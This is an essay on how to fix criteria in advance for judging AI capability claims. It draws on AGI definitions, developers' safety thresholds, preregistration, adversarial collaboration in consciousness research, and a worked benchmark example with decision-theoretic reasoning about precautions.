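It made sense for OpenAI and Microsoft to agree in advance that outside experts would decide, because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. But the announcement didn't name the experts or a test they would use, and the companies didn't publicly say what result would count. Two equally honest panels could have reached opposite verdicts on the same system if one used the definition in OpenAI's charter and the other used ARC Prize's.

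The companies dropped the panel in April 2026, before OpenAI had made any declaration for it to check, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted an unwelcome verdict. Five months later, OpenAI's president said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but there was no longer a panel to examine the claim.

### Capability thresholds in safety policies

AI developers also set criteria in advance when they write safety policies. They define capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities, and state what they will do if a model reaches one. These criteria differ from definitions of AGI because developers have to act on them, often within weeks of finishing a model.

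OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026.

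The criterion worked as an advance criterion should, because OpenAI described the ability beforehand and said so when it judged that a model had reached the threshold. Releasing Astra in the same month didn't necessarily break the policy, which allows a release if the safeguards are strong enough. The weakness is that OpenAI decides whether they are strong enough. The policy is much more specific about the dangerous ability than about how well a safeguard has to work.

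Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, show how the company acted when tests stopped giving a clear answer. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but said that, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out.

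The same difficulty arose in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6 and a different threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that they were no longer useful for ruling out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better supporting software, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

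The tests stopped working because they were easy ones, which can rule an ability out but can't establish that a model has it. Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can do a month-long research project. Running the whole project for every new model would be slow and expensive, so the company uses tasks that take a few hours. A model that fails these almost certainly can't do the project, but one that passes may or may not be able to.

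Anthropic handled the uncertainty about Opus 4 by acting as if the model might have reached the threshold, which kept the policy useful without settling the question. With Opus 4.6, it instead replaced the tests with its employees' judgement. The employees know the work well and may notice weaknesses that short tasks don't reveal. But they were judging their own company's product, and outsiders can't repeat a survey of opinions the way they could repeat a test.

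OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the threshold, while Anthropic said only that Opus 4 might have. Counting both as "crossing a threshold" therefore overstates what Anthropic found.

### Why the criteria failed

In most of these cases, people kept to what they had said, and the difficulties came from how they had designed the criterion rather than from bad faith. The exception is the Microsoft–OpenAI panel, which the companies withdrew before anyone could use it.

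ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's automated tests share a weakness. Their designers knew what a failure would show but had not agreed in advance what to conclude from a pass. The tests were useful while models were failing them, and the weakness was easy to overlook. Once models passed, ARC Prize could leave the question of AGI open, but Anthropic had to decide which protections to apply.

Metaculus had the opposite problem. It defined a pass precisely but tied the conditions to particular tests and to how people trained models in 2020. Marcus and Brundage mostly avoided this by describing kinds of work instead of naming benchmarks. Their tasks should stay useful for longer, but passing them depends more on judges' opinions, so some of the argument about what counts will happen after the results are in.

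The criteria also differ in who applies them. Marcus and Brundage are on opposite sides of their bet, so each has a reason to object if the other stretches the terms. OpenAI and Anthropic apply their thresholds to their own models, and a strict verdict can delay a product or make it more expensive. OpenAI still reached a strict verdict about Astra, but outsiders would more readily trust a verdict in the company's favour if someone else had made it.

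## How to set a criterion before the result is known

Anyone who already knows a result can usually interpret it to suit themselves. Researchers in other sciences have developed ways to limit this, most of which also work for tests of machines.

### Methods from other sciences

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, the method and the planned analysis before collecting the data. Readers can then see whether a researcher measured ten things and reported only the one that worked. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, so neither the researcher nor the editor can suppress an unwelcome finding.

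These methods suit confirmatory research, which tests a prediction. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen contrasts it with exploratory research, in which people start from something that works, change it and see what happens. Nguyen thinks exploration is more common in AI. It is a good way to build better systems, but a high score found while exploring is weaker evidence of an ability than one predicted in advance, because the researchers might have been just as ready to announce a high score on a different test.

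A preregistered test can still be too easy. Under Mayo's idea of a severe test, a result supports a claim only if the test would probably have gone differently had the claim been false. A pass is therefore evidence of an ability only if a system without that ability would probably have failed.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe a model from educational testing that gives each item a guess probability and a slip probability. The guess probability is the chance that a test-taker without the required skills answers correctly, by luck or by a shortcut. The slip probability is the chance that a test-taker with the skills answers incorrectly. Suppose a test has 20 yes-or-no questions and a pass mark of 15. Someone who answers by coin toss passes about 2% of the time, but a system with a shortcut that gives the right answer 80% of the time passes about 80% of the time. Passing is therefore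 strong evidence against guessing but does little to rule out the shortcut, so testers have to say which explanations a pass would rule out.

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell describes Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Hans could answer even when his trainer was absent, and an official study in 1904 judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping. Sending the trainer away was a severe test of whether the trainer was cheating, but not of whether Hans could count.

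In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree in advance what each result will mean. The Cogitate consortium did this for two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays an important part. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find it mainly towards the back of the brain.

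Supporters of both theories endorsed the predictions in the consortium's plan, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The plan sorted possible outcomes into positive results, negative results, and negative results that would be less conclusive because the methods might be at fault.

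*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the experiments. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Workspace theory predicted a brief burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while the picture was visible. The second burst and the lasting synchrony were both mostly missing.

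The consortium had made it harder to explain such failures away. Researchers who supported neither theory collected and analysed the data. They tuned their methods on a third of the sample, then ran the final test on the rest. The consortium had recorded in advance how much each prediction mattered to each theory, so nobody could quietly downgrade one after it failed. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) adds that insensitive measurements can't explain the missing burst, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the picture appeared.

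The dispute continued after the experiment. The consortium declined to give a verdict, and supporters of workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. As Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge, a theorist can revise the claim about brain regions and keep the mathematical core of the theory. But anyone who does so now has to give up a prediction that the theory's supporters endorsed.

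### Proposals for AI

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) proposes deriving a test from the claim it is meant to support. Testers first state the claimed ability, then identify the theory of what that ability involves. They use the theory to work out what a system with the ability must be like and under what conditions this would show. Finally, they check whether the proposed test could distinguish such a system from one that gets the same results in another way.

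Kalaitzidis applies this to a proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI that learns by itself from experience. They would compare the number of trials it needs to learn a new task with the number people need. He objects that a system could match people because its earlier training had prepared it well, without learning much from feedback during the task. He would interrupt the feedback and see whether learning suffers. If the system does just as well without it, the system wasn't learning from the feedback.

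This procedure is most useful for claims about how a system does something, and Kalaitzidis accepts that it needs such claims. He says a benchmark fails if a system without the target mechanism can pass it. That standard is too strict for other claims, because Block's look-up machine could pass any test of conversation. It is more practical to ask how likely a system without the mechanism is to pass.

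Mitchell wants AI researchers to work more like psychologists who study babies and animals. Her six principles ask them to:

- watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines
- look for other explanations and run controls for them
- vary the test items
- investigate how a system gets its answers
- distinguish lacking an ability from being unable to show it
- analyse errors and take negative results seriously

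Mitchell's work with Martha Lewis shows the value of varying test items. A typical question was "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They shuffled the alphabet or replaced some letters with symbols, and told the test-takers the new order. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) turned their review of benchmarks into a checklist with eight headings. They ask designers, among other things, to say which aspects of the ability they have left out, check whether the answer format affects scores, keep some items secret and justify the number of items. They also warn against using items just because they are available. AIME questions, for example, use numbers suited to an exam without calculators, so a good score doesn't show how well a model would handle larger numbers. Designers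 who skip part of the checklist should explain why.

### Writing the criterion

A written criterion that combines these proposals has nine parts.

1. **The exact claim.** Name the ability, the people for comparison and the aspects the claim leaves out. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for such problems but want more clarity about what it shows about logical reasoning. Freiesleben recommends working out how an ability relates to others before designing any test of it.
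2. **The meaning of each outcome.** Cover every possible result, including a middling score and a high score with poor results on the control items. Otherwise both sides can claim the unclear cases.
3. **The test version, harness and budget.** Specify the model, its memory and tools, the number of attempts and the spending limit. If testers use two harnesses, they should say which one decides the matter. They should also limit the number of entries. If a developer privately tries ten variants, each with an independent 5% chance of passing without the ability, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass.
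4. **The human baseline.** Say who the people are, how much time and pay they get, and how you will summarise their scores. Bean and colleagues found that only 32.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed included a comparison with people.
5. **Control items.** Change the items so that the likely shortcuts fail and the ability still works, and give the changed items to people too.
6. **The chance of a pass without the ability.** Write down an estimate and the evidence for it.
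7. **Grounds for rejecting the test.** List the faults that would cancel a result and the evidence each one requires.
8. **The judges.** Include someone who would welcome a pass and someone who would not.
9. **An end date.** Say when the criterion lapses, since tests leak and training methods change.

Mitchell's group, for instance, studied the ability to work out a rule from a few examples using ConceptARC, a set of simple grid puzzles about basic ideas such as "inside and outside". They asked people and three reasoning models to state the rule as well as give the answer. When their answers were correct, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. The models received each colour as a number, and one of them based a rule on those numbers, which someone who saw only colours could not have done.

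The criterion in this table uses both findings. Its figures are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system works out simple rules about shape, number and position from three examples as well as a typical adult does. The claim does not cover learning over several days, or general intelligence. |
| Test | 400 new, unpublished puzzles, each with an original and an altered version |
| Harness and budget | One named model with ordinary memory and no special tools for puzzles; up to $5 a puzzle; one entry, with the average of three runs as its score |
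| Human baseline | 200 paid adults do 40 puzzles each in 90 minutes, before the model takes the test. Their median is 80% on both versions. |
| Control items | The altered version swaps the number codes for the colours. Test-takers also state the rule behind each answer. |
| Chance of a pass without the ability | 5% |
| Grounds for rejection | *Leak:* the system scores at least 10 points lower on 100 fresh puzzles. *Wrong answer key:* the pass disappears after correction. *Shortcut:* a critic writes 100 puzzles on which people score at least 75% and the system scores below 50%. |
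| Judges | The developer and a critic choose one judge each, and those two choose a third. The people who rate the stated rules don't know which ones came from the machine. |
| End date | After 12 months, or earlier if the puzzles leak |

With 400 puzzles, luck will usually change a score of 80% by no more than about four points either way. The system passes if it scores at least 80% on the original puzzles, scores no more than 5 points lower on the altered ones, and states the intended rule behind at least 85% of its correct answers.

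The next table completes the criterion. It gives the estimated chance of each outcome and shows how that outcome would change the opinions of an undecided person, who starts at 0.5, and a sceptic, who starts at 0.02.

| Outcome | Chance with the ability | Chance without it | Undecided, after | Sceptic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 70% | 5% | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| At least 80% on the originals, but fails a control | 5% | 25% | 0.17 | 0.004 |
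| Middling: 50% to 79% on the originals | 20% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Below 50% on the originals | 5% | 40% | 0.11 | 0.003 |

A system with the ability has only a 70% chance of passing because one exactly at the human level would often fall just short by luck. For the same reason, a middling score changes opinions only slightly. It may be good evidence of partial ability, but testers who want to draw that conclusion should say so in advance.

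The controls make a pass much more informative. Without them, any score of at least 80% on the originals would count as a pass. A system with the ability would score that high 75% of the time and one without it 30% of the time, so a pass would raise the undecided person's probability that the system has the ability to only 0.71.

The 5% estimate needs its own evidence, for example from small programs that can only solve grid puzzles. If 20 varied programs all fail, the true chance of a pass could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Testers would need about 60 failures and no passes to justify 5%. At the more cautious 14%, a pass is only five times as likely with the ability as without it, and the sceptic's estimate rises to just 0.093, as in the earlier illustration.

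### When to act without being convinced

A sceptic who puts the probability that the system has the ability at 0.093 can fairly say that it probably doesn't. Whether to take precautions also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Solving grid puzzles is harmless, but the same probability of a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers, could justify precautions.

Let a needless precaution cost 1 unit, and let missing the ability cost 20 units more than taking precautions against it would have. If p is the probability that the system has the ability, precautions have an expected cost of 1 − p, and doing nothing has an expected cost of 20p. Precautions are the better choice when

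20p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/21 ≈ 0.048

If the sceptic's probability that the system has the ability is 0.093, doing nothing has an expected loss of 1.86 units, compared with 0.91 for taking precautions. The sceptic should therefore take precautions, despite still being more than 90% confident that the system lacks the ability. Before the system passed, the probability was 0.02 and the expected losses were 0.40 for doing nothing and 0.98 for taking precautions, so it was reasonable to do nothing. Anthropic similarly acted on a possibility when it decided to protect Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model had reached the threshold.

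If missing the ability does r times as much harm as taking a needless precaution, the threshold for acting is 1/(1 + r). The sceptic at 0.093 should therefore act if r is at least about 10. If the precautions would prevent only half the harm, 10 units instead of 20, the threshold rises to 1/11, or 0.091, which is only just below the sceptic's probability. People should also agree on their estimates of these harms before the test. Otherwise someone who dislikes the result can leave the probability alone and change those estimates.

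A test of a dangerous ability also has to give a capable system a fair chance to show it. When Mitchell's group presented the ConceptARC puzzles as pictures, the models did badly, but they sometimes stated the right rule and failed because they misjudged the grid's size. Someone who looked only at the scores would have underestimated their reasoning.

Suppose we think a system has a 0.10 probability of having a dangerous ability, and that a system without the ability fails the test 95% of the time. If a system with the ability would fail only 30% of the time, a failure lowers our probability to 0.034. This is below the threshold of 0.048 for taking precautions, so we can reasonably do without them. If a poor harness would raise that failure rate to 60%, a failure lowers our probability only to 0.066, which is still above the threshold.

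### Objections to fixing a criterion in advance

Developers can train for a criterion once it is published. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that benchmarks increasingly shape research as well as evaluate it, because researchers gravitate towards work that raises scores. Kalaitzidis adds that people may gradually come to define an ability as whatever the benchmark measures.

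Testers can reduce the problem by publishing the claim, the rules and a few sample puzzles, then writing the remaining puzzles after the developer has finished training the model. Developers could still train the model on similar puzzles, as with the ARC-AGI tests. Whether such practice matters depends on the claim. A learner driver who practises parking learns to park, and a model may acquire a specific skill the same way. But if the claim is that a system learns unfamiliar things quickly, heavy practice on the same kind of puzzle undermines it. The developer should then have to disclose that practice, and testers should add puzzles in an unannounced format.

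Testers also can't list every way to pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure. In 2007, psychologists reported that infants who saw one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down preferred the helper. They had controlled for several simpler explanations, such as a preference for upward movement. Five years later, a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top. When they made it bounce in both scenes, infants showed no preference. The original study's lead researcher disputed this in 2015, and in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

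The 2007 team couldn't reasonably have been expected to list bouncing in advance, so the estimated chance of a pass without the ability should allow for routes that nobody has thought of. Under the puzzle criterion, a critic can also suggest any shortcut, even one they think of after the pass, but they have to write new puzzles that people can solve and the system can't. This allows honest late objections but makes it hard to keep up an excuse.

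Testers can amend a criterion after setting it, so they aren't bound to a test they later discover is bad. The Cogitate researchers published amendments to their preregistration along with the original, which let readers see what had changed. Changes made before anyone knows the result do little harm if they are public. If testers discover a fault after the result is known, and the criterion didn't cover it, they can report both the original verdict and the revised one, then run a new test to find out which is right.

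Researchers also shouldn't use a failure under the criterion to decide which research continues. Lotfi and colleagues recall that around 2000, a method called the support vector machine seemed to do better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the time, and researchers shifted their attention to it. Neural networks later became the foundation of modern AI. Even if the benchmarks compared the two methods fairly at the time, they were a poor predictor of what neural networks could do with more data and faster computers.
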